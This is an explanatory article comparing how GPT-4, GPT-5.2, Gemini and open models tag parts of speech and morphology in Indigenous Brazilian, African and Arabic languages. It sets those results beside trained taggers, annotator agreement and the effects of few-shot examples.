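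Punctuation inflates GPT-4's scores. In Akuntsu, Tupinambá and Apurinã, its three best languages, 22 or 23% of tokens are punctuation marks, which GPT-4 can tag without knowing the language. The whole Karo treebank has only three punctuation marks. If GPT-4 tagged all the punctuation correctly, its 49.5% accuracy on Akuntsu means it tagged about 35% of the actual words correctly.

A program that labelled punctuation marks correctly and gave every other token the language's most common tag would average at least 38% accuracy over the 12 languages, compared with GPT-4's 33.8%. The 38% estimate comes from whole treebanks, some of which have changed size since the study, and the sentences that GPT-4 tagged may have a different mix of tags. The program would also need to know each language's most common tag, which is the pronoun in Madi-Jarawara and the verb in Makurap. Even so, anyone who used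 GPT-4's output as a draft would have had to correct about two tags in three.

### "Okay" and "oho"

Adelani and colleagues print two sentences that GPT-4 tagged badly.

| Language | Word | Treebank | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karo | *awero* | NOUN | NOUN |
| Karo | *toba* | VERB | NOUN |
| Karo | *okay* | AUX | INTJ |
| Guajajara | *Oho* | VERB | INTJ |
| Guajajara | *kaapii* | NOUN | VERB |
| Guajajara | *rehe* | ADP | ADV |
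| Guajajara | . | PUNCT | PUNCT |

In Karo, *okay* is a first-person singular future auxiliary, roughly "I will", and is unrelated to the English word. The treebank also contains *ekay* for the second person and *aʔkay* for the third, and the verb *ken* has the matching forms *oken*, *eken* and *aʔken*. The *o-* is therefore the ordinary Karo marker for "I". The Karo treebank never uses the interjection label, so GPT-4 would be wrong whenever it gave a Karo word that label.

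The Guajajara word *oho*, a third-person form of the verb *ho*, resembles the English "oh" and is spelled like the old-fashioned English interjection "oho". It is the most frequent verb form in the Universal Dependencies treebank for Guajajara, where it appears 44 times as a main verb and 78 times as an auxiliary, or about once every ten sentences.

Adelani and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 tagged these words as if they were English. The mistake could equally come from a lack of grammatical knowledge or a lack of vocabulary. Someone who knew that Karo puts auxiliaries after the verb, and that *o-* means "I", could work out *okay* without having seen it before. But a model trained on plenty of German does not confuse German *also* ("so") or *die* (an article) with the English words, however much German grammar differs from English. Similarly, a model trained on even a modest amount of Guajajara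 would have encountered *oho* many times and would not tag it as an interjection, though it would still need the grammar to decide whether a particular *oho* was a main verb or an auxiliary.

The other errors in the two sentences, on *toba*, *kaapii* and *rehe*, cannot be explained this way, because none of these words looks like an English word with the tag GPT-4 chose. After tagging *oho* as an interjection, GPT-4 may have tagged the next word as a verb because the sentence otherwise lacked one, which would explain one of these errors. The two sentences were picked as illustrations, so they cannot show how common false matches with English are, and Adelani and colleagues do not count them.

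Some errors would remain even if GPT-4 knew every word. Guajajara has no separate class of adjectives, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD for Guajajara*, so the annotators never use that label. "Spotted jaguar" is *jawar pinim*, two roots side by side, and "I am tired" has the same structure as "I have hair". A model that goes by the English translation will tag *pinim* as an adjective, the same mistake as with Wolof *gaaw*. *UD for Makurap* also describes a language without adjectives, in which "the thief man" is *kito moke*, literally "man thief". The prompt still included the adjective label for both languages. A breakdown of errors by label would show how many mistakes this caused. It would also be one of the few places in the data where errors caused by grammatical differences could be separated from those caused by unknown words.

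### Labelling the parts of words

Later experiments on Indigenous languages of the Americas have used more detailed labels than POS tags and given the models more help. Interlinear glossing labels each part of a word. For example, Guajajara *he=∅-keneʔo*, "I am tired", is glossed "1.SG=Cont-tired", where "Cont" labels an unpronounced grammatical prefix. For a polysynthetic language, a gloss records much of the grammar that a single tag such as VERB leaves out.

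*Prompt and circumstance* (Elsner and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on glossing seven languages, including Arapaho from the United States, Gitksan from Canada and Uspanteko from Guatemala. GPT-4o could barely complete sentences in the test languages by itself. For each word, the prompt named the language and gave a translation of the sentence, up to six labelled examples with the same or a similar word, and the glosses that the word usually received. This is few-shot prompting with retrieval from labelled data, so the results are not comparable with Adelani and colleagues' zero-shot scores.

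The table shows the share of words with the right gloss. "Copying" means giving each word its most frequent gloss in the training data. The winner is a small model trained for the task, which was the best system in a 2023 competition on the same languages.

| Language | Copying | GPT-4o | Best of GPT-4o's three guesses | Competition winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arapaho | 71.6% | 66.2% | 71.0% | 78.8% |
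| Uspanteko | 69.1% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Gitksan | 20.1% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

Elsner and Liu write that GPT-4o beat copying in every language, but in their own figures it did so for only one of these three, Gitksan. To save money, they ran GPT-4o on only the first 100 Arapaho test sentences, so that comparison is approximate. The amount of labelled data probably matters a great deal, since Arapaho has about 39,000 training sentences and Gitksan has 31. The third column shows the results if a person picks the best of three suggestions, which is closer to how a linguist would use the system.

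GPT-4o also used English when glossing Uspanteko. It wrote "woman" 31 times, although the prompt named the language and its instructions and labelled examples made clear that the glosses should be in Spanish. Better prompting alone may therefore not remove the tendency towards English that Adelani and colleagues noticed.

Other researchers have given models a written grammar of the language. In *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) hid one word in each of 19,612 glossed examples from 18 languages, including 1,143 examples from Yauyos Quechua in Peru. They asked open models to choose the missing word and its gloss from four options. Every model did better with more linguistic information, such as the glosses of the other words and the relevant passage from the grammar. The translation sometimes reveals the missing word, so part of that improvement may not come from grammatical reasoning.

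Yang, Hammerly and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*, built an agent that searches reference grammars to answer questions such as whether a language has definite articles. They used 25 grammars, including those of Aguaruna in Peru and Chácobo in Bolivia. The agent's answers agreed closely with those of expert linguists when it could read the grammar's explanations, but it had difficulty when it had only glossed examples. Zero-shot tagging provides neither explanations nor glossed examples, so the result does not show how such a model would tag raw text. But it suggests that a written grammar, which exists even for Karo, could make up for some of the missing text.

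The data for repeating the Brazilian experiment has also improved, at least for Nheengatu, whose treebank is now about twice the size of the one Adelani and colleagues used. De Alencar's *Enhancing a Nheengatu Morphosyntactic Analyzer for Word Formation and Non-standard Language* reports that it is also the second largest for any Amerindian language in Universal Dependencies. De Alencar annotates it with Yauti, an analyser written for Nheengatu that lets an annotator attach special tags to words it does not recognise. These treebanks are public, however, so a model released in 2026 may have seen the labelled sentences in pretraining, and a high score could partly reflect memorisation. Newly labelled sentences would avoid this problem, and even a hundred per language would be more than Adelani and colleagues had for Makurap, Kaapor and Madi-Jarawara.

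## Nine African languages tagged by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

GPT-4 tagged Yorùbá and Wolof far better than the Indigenous languages of Brazil, but two languages are too few to explain why. Buzaaba and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and two smaller open models on the nine African languages in AfriSUD, which they published in June 2026. With no labelled examples, Gemini tagged 80.2% of tokens correctly on average, GPT-5.2 76.4% and GPT-4o 72.3%.

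Gemini's scores ranged from 64.9% on isiXhosa to 88.9% on Wolof. Adding five labelled sentences to the prompt raised the isiXhosa score by 16 points but barely changed the scores for Naija and Runyankore. Much of the apparent difficulty of isiXhosa, Kinyarwanda and Hausa therefore seems to come from missing information about how the annotators chose to label certain words, although the grammar often made a choice necessary.

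### How the treebanks were made

Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Runyankore and isiXhosa are Bantu languages. Wolof, Yorùbá and Efik belong to other branches of the same Niger-Congo family. Hausa is Afroasiatic, like Arabic, and Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin, is an English-based creole. For seven of the languages, the text is mostly news from MasakhaPOS, the dataset by Dione and colleagues. The Runyankore sentences are translations, and the Efik ones come from school primers. The treebanks are small, ranging from 464 sentences for isiXhosa to 1,491 for Swahili.

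Each team had a coordinator and two annotators, all native speakers, who first practised on ten sentences. Wolof, Naija and Yorùbá already had public treebanks, so a parser trained on existing data produced a first draft for the annotators to correct. The other six teams annotated from scratch.

AfriSUD follows Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant of Universal Dependencies that links words differently. For example, the head of "in the house", the word on which the others depend, is "in" under SUD and "house" under Universal Dependencies. Both schemes use the same 17 part-of-speech tags.

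The model received a sentence already divided into tokens and had to give the dictionary form, tag, head and relation of each token. Adelani and colleagues had asked GPT-4 only for tags, but requesting the other three items probably lowers tagging accuracy only slightly. In a test on 25 English sentences in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini tagged 89.6% of tokens correctly as part of a full parse and 91.1% when asked for tags alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

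### The scores

The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the three large models, then Gemini's accuracy with five examples. The last column gives the accuracy of AfroXLMR-large-76L, a multilingual encoder adapted to African languages, which Buzaaba and colleagues fine-tuned on each treebank.

| Language | Type | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Gemini, five examples | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
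| Wolof | agglutinative | 88.9% | 82.9% | 76.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Naija | isolating | 85.7% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| Swahili | agglutinative | 85.7% | 84.4% | 71.4% | 87.4% | 92.3% |
| Runyankore | agglutinative | 84.2% | 78.5% | 76.6% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Efik | agglutinative | 79.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | agglutinative | 79.6% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
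| Yorùbá | isolating | 77.0% | 77.5% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| Hausa | fusional | 72.3% | 71.3% | 72.6% | 84.6% | 92.7% |
| isiXhosa | agglutinative | 64.9% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| Average in the paper | | 80.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% | 86.7% | 90.6% |

The paper's zero-shot averages are slightly higher than the plain column means of 79.8%, 74.9% and 71.5%, but the models rank in the same order either way.

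Gemma 3, Google's open model, averaged 60.1% zero-shot with 12 billion parameters and 64.4% with 27 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller version on all nine treebanks together raised its average to 80.9%, about level with zero-shot Gemini. Although the fine-tuned Gemma received only the raw sentence and had to divide it into tokens itself, it still beat Gemini given five examples on isiXhosa (83.1%) and Yorùbá (86.9%).

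Dione and colleagues released the MasakhaPOS tags in 2023, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of these sentences with their labels. There is little sign that this helped Gemini overall, since it averaged 82.0% on Efik and Runyankore, which are not in MasakhaPOS, and 79.2% on the seven languages that are. Wolof may be an exception. Its annotators corrected draft tags from a parser trained on existing treebank data, so their labels probably follow conventions that Gemini could have learned from the public Wolof treebank.

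No published test of African-language POS tagging seems to use a newer model than Gemini 3.1 Pro. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field in October, but the newest models it compares are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, and its tasks do not include tagging.

### Does the type of language explain the ranking?

Gemini averaged 80.5% on the six languages that Buzaaba and colleagues class as agglutinative and just over 81% on the two they class as isolating. Scores for the agglutinative languages range over 24 points, from isiXhosa at the bottom to Wolof at the top, and isolating Yorùbá scores almost nine points below agglutinative Swahili. The four Bantu languages all have noun classes and mark subject and tense within the verb, but their scores run from 64.9% to 85.7%. Hausa, the only language they class as fusional, has the second-lowest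 score, but one language is too few to judge a whole type by, and Dione and colleagues class Hausa as agglutinative.

Measuring the variety of word forms might work better than assigning languages to categories. Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum (2026), in *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum*, did this for seven of the treebanks. They moved a 500-token window along each text and averaged the share of distinct forms in it. This share is high when a language makes many forms from one stem. isiXhosa scored 0.80, or about 400 distinct forms in 500 tokens. Kinyarwanda scored 0.67, Swahili 0.63, Yorùbá 0.59, Wolof and Hausa 0.57, and Naija 0.54.

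Across the seven languages, variety and Gemini's zero-shot accuracy correlate at −0.67, but without isiXhosa the correlation is −0.09. Guan and colleagues, in a study of parsers, also warn that isiXhosa has a disproportionate influence on their estimates. The variety measure also depends on how each team divided its words. The Kinyarwanda team split words into pieces, which tends to lower variety, while the isiXhosa team kept them whole.

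The amount of available text does not predict the ranking either. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the non-English documents in FineWeb2, a large web collection for training language models, according to Azime and colleagues. Swahili has one of the larger shares, which fits its good score. However, Dione and colleagues could collect only 2.3 megabytes of news in Wolof, Gemini's best language, compared with 17.3 in isiXhosa and 46.1 in Hausa. One team's news collection is only a rough guide to what Google trained on, but it gives no reason to expect Hausa to score 17 points below Wolof.

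### What five examples change

Buzaaba and colleagues excluded a tenth of each treebank from the test, drew the example sentences at random from that tenth, and averaged the results over five draws. The table shows each model's gain in percentage points and roughly how many labelled tokens five average-length sentences contain.

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Labelled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
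| isiXhosa | +16.1 | +13.0 | +8.8 | 86 |
| Kinyarwanda | +12.4 | +14.7 | +12.1 | 122 |
| Hausa | +12.3 | +11.0 | +4.1 | 118 |
| Yorùbá | +7.8 | +6.0 | +1.7 | 79 |
| Efik | +3.0 | +10.1 | +10.8 | 53 |
| Wolof | +2.9 | +5.4 | +11.1 | 106 |
| Swahili | +1.7 | +2.5 | +1.3 | 126 |
| Naija | +0.7 | +1.3 | +3.6 | 122 |
| Runyankore | +0.7 | +5.4 | +3.9 | 44 |

Eighty-six isiXhosa tokens narrowed the gap between Gemini and the trained encoder from 21.9 points to 5.8. A model can't learn much vocabulary from so few tokens, since 500 tokens of isiXhosa contain about 400 different forms, but it can learn how the team tags the kinds of word that appear in almost every sentence.

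The zero-shot scores also suggest that the models were missing the annotators' conventions. On Hausa, Kinyarwanda and isiXhosa, the three large models scored within about three points of each other. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-4o on these languages, although it beat GPT-4o by 13.0 points on Swahili, 8.7 on Yorùbá and 6.9 on Wolof. When both models had five examples, GPT-5.2 was ahead on Hausa, Kinyarwanda and isiXhosa by 2.1 to 5.6 points. Perhaps GPT-5.2 knew these three languages better, but without examples lost the same points as GPT-4o to labelling decisions that neither could guess. In Kinyarwanda, all five models, including both versions of Gemma, gained between 12.1 and 14.7 points from the examples, although their zero-shot scores ranged from 70.2% to 79.6%.

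Some of this pattern could arise because low scores leave more room for improvement. But GPT-5.2 had the most room on Efik, where it was 29 points behind the trained encoder, and it gained less there than on isiXhosa, Kinyarwanda or Hausa. Its problem with Efik looks like missing knowledge of the language, since Gemini scored 79.7% on the same tokens and labels with no examples, while GPT-5.2 reached only 66.0% with five. GPT-4o had a similar weakness in Swahili, where five examples raised its score only from 71.4% to 72.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 84.4% with none.

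Small gains are harder to interpret. In Runyankore, Gemini was already within 2.6 points of the trained encoder, and the sentences are so short that five of them contain only 44 tokens. Sentence length cannot explain the small gain in Naija, where five sentences contain about 122 tokens. The trained encoder still beat Gemini by 4.6 points in Naija, so the Naija treebank has regularities that can be learned from a thousand labelled sentences but not from five.

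Examples also help in English, which the models know well. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) tested two open models on parsing 2,077 English sentences, counting a token as correct if both its head and its relation were right. One model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 64.7% with no examples, 67.3% with three fixed examples, and 72.4% with three examples whose tag sequences resembled that of the test sentence. Afridi and colleagues suggest that the examples help a model apply the label conventions. Human annotators need similar help. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes how experts who join a medical annotation project still practise on a few labelled documents, because knowing the subject does not teach them how the project applies its labels.

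A result from another set of labels also makes it less likely that Gemini's isiXhosa score reflects poor knowledge of the language. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports that the open model Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.6% on the isiXhosa part of MasakhaPOS, the source of AfriSUD's isiXhosa text. Llama, a 2024 model, is unlikely to know more isiXhosa than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Llama's prompt contained no examples either, the MasakhaPOS labels are probably closer than AfriSUD's to those a model uses by default, though the two tests also differ in their prompts and exact sentences.

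### Words with more than one defensible tag

The grammar may contribute to these errors even if they are a matter of convention. IsiXhosa speakers have to decide whether a word is a noun or a whole predicate, which English speakers rarely do. In the proverb *umntu ngumntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other people", all three words have the stem *-ntu*. *Umntu* is a noun, but *ngumntu*, "is a person", could be a noun by its stem or a verb by its role in the sentence, and *ngabantu*, "through people", could be a noun or an adverb. Dione and colleagues note that a class prefix can change a word's category in isiXhosa.

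Constructions without a separate word for "is" are very common in the isiXhosa treebank. The isiXhosa team gave about one token in nine the relation for clefts, sentences like "it is Thandi who left", while no other team used it more than 3.5 times per thousand tokens. Buzaaba and colleagues link this frequency to the missing copula. One wrong guess about how to tag such words, repeated throughout the test, could account for much of Gemini's 16-point gain.

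Something similar may have happened in Hausa. In *sun tafi*, "they went", *sun* expresses both "they" and the completed action, so it could be tagged as a pronoun or an auxiliary. The Hausa team evidently tagged many such words as auxiliaries, because relations between an auxiliary and its verb occur 114 times per thousand tokens, more often than in any other AfriSUD treebank. A model that tagged all of these words as pronouns would lose about 11 points, close to the 12 that Gemini gained when given five examples. Buzaaba and colleagues do not break the models' tagging errors down by label, so the match could be a coincidence.

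The annotators looked at the tense markers around Kinyarwanda *gukora* to decide whether it was a verb or a noun, a problem English also has with "swimming". The Kinyarwanda team had to make a tagging decision more often with possessives. In *igitabo cy'umwana*, "the child's book", the linking word *cy'* could be an adposition, because it means "of", or a determiner, because it agrees in class with "book". The team used a special possessive relation 63 times per thousand tokens, while every other team used it fewer than four times. If the team gave the linking words a tag that the models did not expect, the models' scores would fall by up to six points, and a single example sentence might be enough to show the models the team's choice.

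The team's rule for Yorùbá *ni* was to tag it as a verb if it follows a subject and as a subordinating conjunction if it heads a subordinate clause. Universal Dependencies normally tags a copula as an auxiliary, so a model that understood the sentence and followed the general guidelines could still be wrong by the team's rule. *Ni* also marks the word that a sentence emphasises. In these sentences, the annotators made *ni* the head, but Gemini chose the main verb.

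Serial verbs, two or more verbs in a row with no conjunction, can also make it unclear which words are verbs. Dione and colleagues give the Yorùbá sentence *Olú gbàgbé pé Bolá tí jàde*, "Olu forgot that Bola has gone". *Pé* comes from a verb meaning "say", and one analysis treats "forgot" and *pé* as two verbs in series. But *pé* can begin a sentence, as Yorùbá conjunctions do, and it cannot form a noun by doubling, though every Yorùbá verb can. Dione and colleagues take this as evidence that it is a conjunction. The word's origin and its meaning here are not enough for a model to determine the tag.

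When parsing with no examples, Gemini never labeled the relation for serial verbs correctly, but it attached 46% of those tokens to the correct head. For possessives, it also got every relation wrong but 65% of heads right. The zero scores on relations are poor evidence about its grasp of grammar, because the instructions printed in the paper do not list the relation names, and a model can hardly guess that one team used a special label for possessives.

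The errors on auxiliaries are more serious, because Gemini found the correct head only 39% of the time. In Naija, auxiliaries for tense, aspect and ability, such as *don*, *dey*, *fit* and *go*, can follow one another, each depending on the one before. Gemini tended to link them as if they were main verbs with objects. *Go* marks the future in Naija but is also an ordinary verb, so the same misreading could lead Gemini to tag the auxiliary as VERB instead of AUX. That would be a grammatical error, and the tiny gain on Naija suggests that five examples did little to correct it.

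How each team split words also affects the task. The Yorùbá team separated *sílé*, "in house", into *sí* and *ilé*, which are easy to tag as an adposition and a noun. The Efik team split verbs into fragments of a letter or two, which are hard to recognise outside their word. The Hausa team kept *ma'aurata*, "married couple", whole, although it contains a prefix and a root meaning "marry". The prompt supplied these divisions, but the models still had to work out what each fragment was. Splitting alone does not explain the ranking. With five examples, Gemini gained 3.0 to 12.4 points on the languages whose teams split words (Efik, Yorùbá and Kinyarwanda), and 1.7 to 16.1 on those whose teams kept them whole (Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa).

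Even a trained tagger struggles with function words in some of these languages. On the isiXhosa part of MasakhaPOS, the best tagger that Dione and colleagues trained got 90% of verbs and 87% of nouns right, but only 69% of adpositions and 17% of auxiliaries. Narzary and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern for Gemini in Bodo. When affixes replace most function words, a tagger has few examples of the remaining ones to learn from.

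### Model scores beside human agreement

When two annotators disagree about a token, at most one of them can match the final label. The Yorùbá annotators agreed on 82.0% of tokens, so their average accuracy against the final labels could be at most 91.0%. The table shows this upper limit beside the model scores for the four languages with enough double annotation.

| Language | Two annotators agree | Annotator matches final labels, at most | Gemini, zero-shot | Gemini, five examples | Trained encoder |
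|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runyankore | 97.0% | 98.5% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Efik | 95.2% | 97.6% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 89.6% | 94.8% | 79.6% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| Yorùbá | 82.0% | 91.0% | 77.0% | 84.8% | 91.8% |

With five examples, Gemini matches the final Kinyarwanda and Yorùbá labels more often than two annotators match each other. It is still below the limit in the third column, so this result isn't superhuman. The trained encoder slightly exceeds that limit in both languages because it could learn from the labels the teams had settled on.

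In Runyankore and Efik, by contrast, the annotators almost always agreed, but Gemini still falls 14 to 18 points short of them, and giving it five examples barely helps. The trained encoder does little better. Each of these treebanks has about 8,500 tokens, roughly 5,900 of them used for training, compared with about 23,000 for Kinyarwanda. A shortage of labels and text is a more likely cause of the errors than disputed conventions. The Efik annotators measured their agreement on 19,784 tokens, more than twice as many as the finished treebank contains, so the figure may not hold for the sentences that were kept.

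The Yorùbá agreement may be too high, because both annotators were correcting the same machine draft. The annotators of the isiXhosa part of MasakhaPOS also worked mostly from a draft, and they agreed completely on 98.4% of sentences. For sentences of 17 tokens, that implies agreement on about 99.9% of tokens. In closely related isiZulu, the annotators agreed completely on 64.6% of sentences. A gap that large probably reflects how the teams worked more than how hard the languages are.

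Agreement between human annotators also doesn't show whether the labels are linguistically sound. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, point out that matching the reference labels measures conformity to a definition, and that some disagreements reflect defensible readings. A Yorùbá linguist who preferred AUX for *ni*, for example, would be marked wrong just as Gemini was.

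### Borrowing labels from another language

Dione and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR-base, a smaller encoder of the same family, on labelled text in one source language at a time and tested it on the 20 languages of MasakhaPOS. Average accuracy was 53.1% with Romanian as the source, 52.6% with English, 48.1% with Wolof and 36.9% with Arabic. They included Romanian because earlier research had found it the best source for the largest number of languages.

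They then adapted the encoder to each target language with unlabelled text, mostly news, using two methods. One changes a small share of the encoder's parameters, and the other adds small trainable modules called adapters. With English labels, the adapters raised the average to 66.0%. Wolof, which the encoder had not seen in pretraining, rose from 35.9% to 75.2% with adapters and to 78.2% with the other method. isiXhosa, which the encoder had seen, rose from 45.9% to 57.1% with adapters and not at all with the other method. The main obstacle in Wolof was lack of text, which a few megabytes largely fixed, but something else limited the results in isiXhosa.

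Training on a related language helped isiXhosa more than extra text did. When Dione and colleagues trained the encoder on chiShona, another Bantu language, it tagged isiXhosa with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 45.9% when trained on English. The same change raised accuracy from 48.8% to 67.9% on isiZulu and from 57.8% to 75.0% on Luganda. Combining English, Romanian, Wolof and chiShona labels with adaptation to the target language gave the best overall average, 72.1%.

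chiShona resembles isiXhosa in grammar, but its labels also came from the same project, under the same guidelines, so the benefit could come from either. Dione and colleagues also tried Kinyarwanda and Swahili as sources. Both are Bantu languages from the same project, and both did worse than chiShona. Neither the family nor the guidelines can therefore be the whole explanation. The encoder trained on chiShona was also still 29 points short of the 88.7% that a larger encoder reached after training on isiXhosa itself.

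## Arabic: much training text, very different grammar

Bodo, Karo and isiXhosa are all short of digital text, so scarcity could explain almost any error a model makes in them. Standard Arabic is a useful control because its grammar is also very different from English, but it has plenty of text. In *Arabic Language*, Artificial Analysis' ranking of models by their reasoning in Arabic, Gemini 3 Flash scores 92 and the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 93. If a model that scores this high mislabels Arabic words, a shortage of text cannot be the whole reason. Arabic is an imperfect control, though, because Mubarak, Hawasly and Mohamed, in *Nahw*, a test of Arabic grammar, still count it as low-resource on the grounds that high-quality data is limited.

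Adel and colleagues tested four language models on Arabic. With no examples, Gemini 3 Flash gave 92.6% of tokens the right UPOS label, about the same as GPT-4 in English. When it had to get 14 grammatical features right for each word, its accuracy was 48.8%, against 96.3% for a trained tagger. Adding ten labelled sentences to the prompt raised this accuracy to 86.6%. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the treebank's labelling rules.

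### What one Arabic word carries

The root *k-t-b*, "write", becomes *maktūb*, "written", in the passive participle pattern. Short words then attach to the result. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models produce Arabic word forms, gives the example *wa-yaktubūna-hā*, "and they write it", which is written as one word in Arabic.

Arabic writers normally leave out short vowels. Most case endings are short vowels, so a reader has to work out a noun's case from the rest of the sentence. Leaving out vowels also makes different words look alike, though some forms are ambiguous even with their vowels. For example, the verb *stçwd* can mean "you will return" or "she will return". Adel and colleagues translate it as "you will return" in their sample sentence, but their printed analysis marks it as third person.

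Large models handle missing vowels fairly well. *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?* (Toyin, Magdy and Al Darmaki, 2026) compared 12 language models with four specialised programs at restoring vowel marks and similar signs in Arabic and Yorùbá. Many of the language models did better than the specialised programs, though smaller ones added material that was not in the text.

The Arabic tagging test covers 14 features. The first is word class, chosen from 35 labels. Verbs also have aspect, mood, voice and person, and nouns have case and state (definite, indefinite or possessed). Two more features are gender and number. The last five are for attached pieces: a question particle, a conjunction, a preposition and an article at the front of the word, and a pronoun at the end.

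### Coarse labels and full bundles

The test used 1,963 sentences, or 63,172 words, from the Penn Arabic Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled news text. The language models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 4 Scout. Each prompt listed the features and their permitted values and gave the sentence as a fixed list of words. The trained tagger was CAMeL Tools, which learned from the treebank's 477,512 training words.

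The UPOS scores come from a Universal Dependencies version of the same treebank. This version counts attached pieces as separate tokens, for a total of 74,125. The models had to parse each sentence as well as tag it.

| System | UPOS, no examples | UPOS, ten examples | All 14 features, no examples | All 14 features, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.6% | 94.8% | 48.8% | 86.6% |
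| GPT-5.2 | 91.5% | 94.2% | 39.7% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 | 88.4% | 92.7% | 13.9% | 76.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.3% | 91.4% | 7.7% | 57.4% |
| CAMeL Tools (trained) | – | – | 96.3% | – |

GPT-5.2's zero-shot accuracy was 91.5% on Arabic, while on the AfriSUD test, which had a similar format, it ranged from 55.9% on Efik to 85.2% on Naija. A grammar very unlike that of English therefore lowers accuracy on coarse labels by only a few points when the model was trained on plenty of text in the language. The number of labels also seems to matter little, since Gemini chose the right one of the Penn treebank's 35 word-class labels for 92.5% of words.

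Accuracy drops to 48.8% mostly because Gemini has to get all 14 features right at once. Its accuracy on individual features averaged 93.0%, ranging from 79.6% for the attached article to 99.8% for aspect. If its errors were independent, multiplying the 14 accuracies would give a 36% chance of getting every feature right.

The real score is higher because errors cluster in the same words. A model that mistakes a noun for a verb gets at least seven features of that one word wrong: the part of speech, the aspect, mood, voice and person it adds, and the case and state it leaves out. Gemini made about 97 feature errors per 100 words, but they fell on only 51 words. GPT-5.2's errors clustered even more. It scored 39.7%, whereas independent errors would have given it 22%. Complete clustering would have given Gemini 79.6%, the accuracy of its weakest feature.

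Of Gemini's 97 errors per 100 words, 44 were in the five slots for attached pieces, and many of these look like confusion between "0", for no attached piece, and "na", for not applicable. Each slot accepts both. The prompt doesn't explain when to use which, and knowing Arabic isn't enough to work it out. In the sample sentence, the preposition "in" has "na" in the article slot and "0" in the other four, while the question mark has "na" in all five. Gemini got the question-particle slot wrong on 5.3% of words, although very few words in news text have an attached question particle. With ten examples, its errors in the five slots fell from 44 to fewer than two per 100 words.

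In the Universal Dependencies version, where attached pieces are already separate tokens, each bundle consists of the UPOS label and 12 other features. With no examples, Gemini got 66.1% of these bundles right and GPT-5.2 56.4%, about 17 points more than on the Penn labels for what appear to be the same sentences. With ten examples, Gemini did worse on the Universal Dependencies bundles than on the Penn labels, scoring 77.7%, nine points below its Penn score. One possible reason is that the Universal Dependencies prompt also required the parse.

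Exact-bundle accuracy also understates how useful the tags are. Adel and colleagues gave each model its own predicted features as a hint when it parsed raw text. GPT-5.2's zero-shot parsing accuracy rose from 52.3% to 57.4%, although fewer than 40% of its bundles were right. Gemini gained 0.6 points, and the two open models got worse.

### Similar examples and random ones

Adel and colleagues used Qwen3 on a separate development set to compare several ways of choosing examples from their pool of 15,000 labelled sentences. They tried the sentences that shared the most character sequences with the test sentence, the sentences closest to it in meaning, random sentences, and the least similar ones. They measured shared character sequences with ChrF++, the score that Dhawan and colleagues used for Bodo translations, and closeness in meaning with an Arabic encoder. The table shows exact-bundle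 accuracy, which was 14.1% with no examples.

| Examples chosen | One | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar in characters | 59.5% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 78.0% |
| Most similar in meaning | 59.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Random | 45.0% | 56.7% | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Least similar in characters | 21.4% | 23.6% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Least similar in meaning | 16.5% | 20.1% | 23.3% | 29.0% |

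One example sentence with characters similar to the input's helped as much as five random ones. Shared characters often mean shared words or stems, so the model may be able to copy part of the analysis. Comparing characters also finds stems that appear with different attached pieces, which comparing whole words would miss.

Random examples still produced 52 of the 64 points gained by going from no examples to ten similar ones. They contain only about 320 words, so, like the five AfriSUD examples in isiXhosa, they probably taught the model labelling conventions more than vocabulary. The least similar sentences barely helped, so seeing the output format is not enough. Those sentences may be unusual, such as fragments or lists, with few of the constructions found in an ordinary news report.

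### What the examples cost

Each of the 1,963 test sentences gets its own ten examples, and the method used 7,650 different training sentences in total. They contain 290,559 words, 61% of the words in the training set. Even one example per test sentence required 1,224 labelled sentences, more than some of the AfriSUD treebanks contain. The hand-tagged Bodo corpus, with about 240,000 tokens, is one of the few in a low-resource language that could support this method at a similar scale. Anyone with that much labelled text can also train a tagger, and in Arabic the trained tagger was still almost ten points better.

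CAMeL Tools was also much faster, tagging the test set in 1.2 minutes at no charge. With ten examples per prompt, Gemini took almost 27 hours and cost $108 (about $1.70 per thousand words), while GPT-5.2 took under three hours and cost $146 (about $2.30 per thousand words). The open models had no usage fees but ran for 22 hours (Qwen3) and 35 hours (Llama) on a machine with four high-end graphics processors. For a small language, labelled sentences would probably be a bigger obstacle than money, since tagging a 100,000-word text with Gemini would cost about $170 at these rates.

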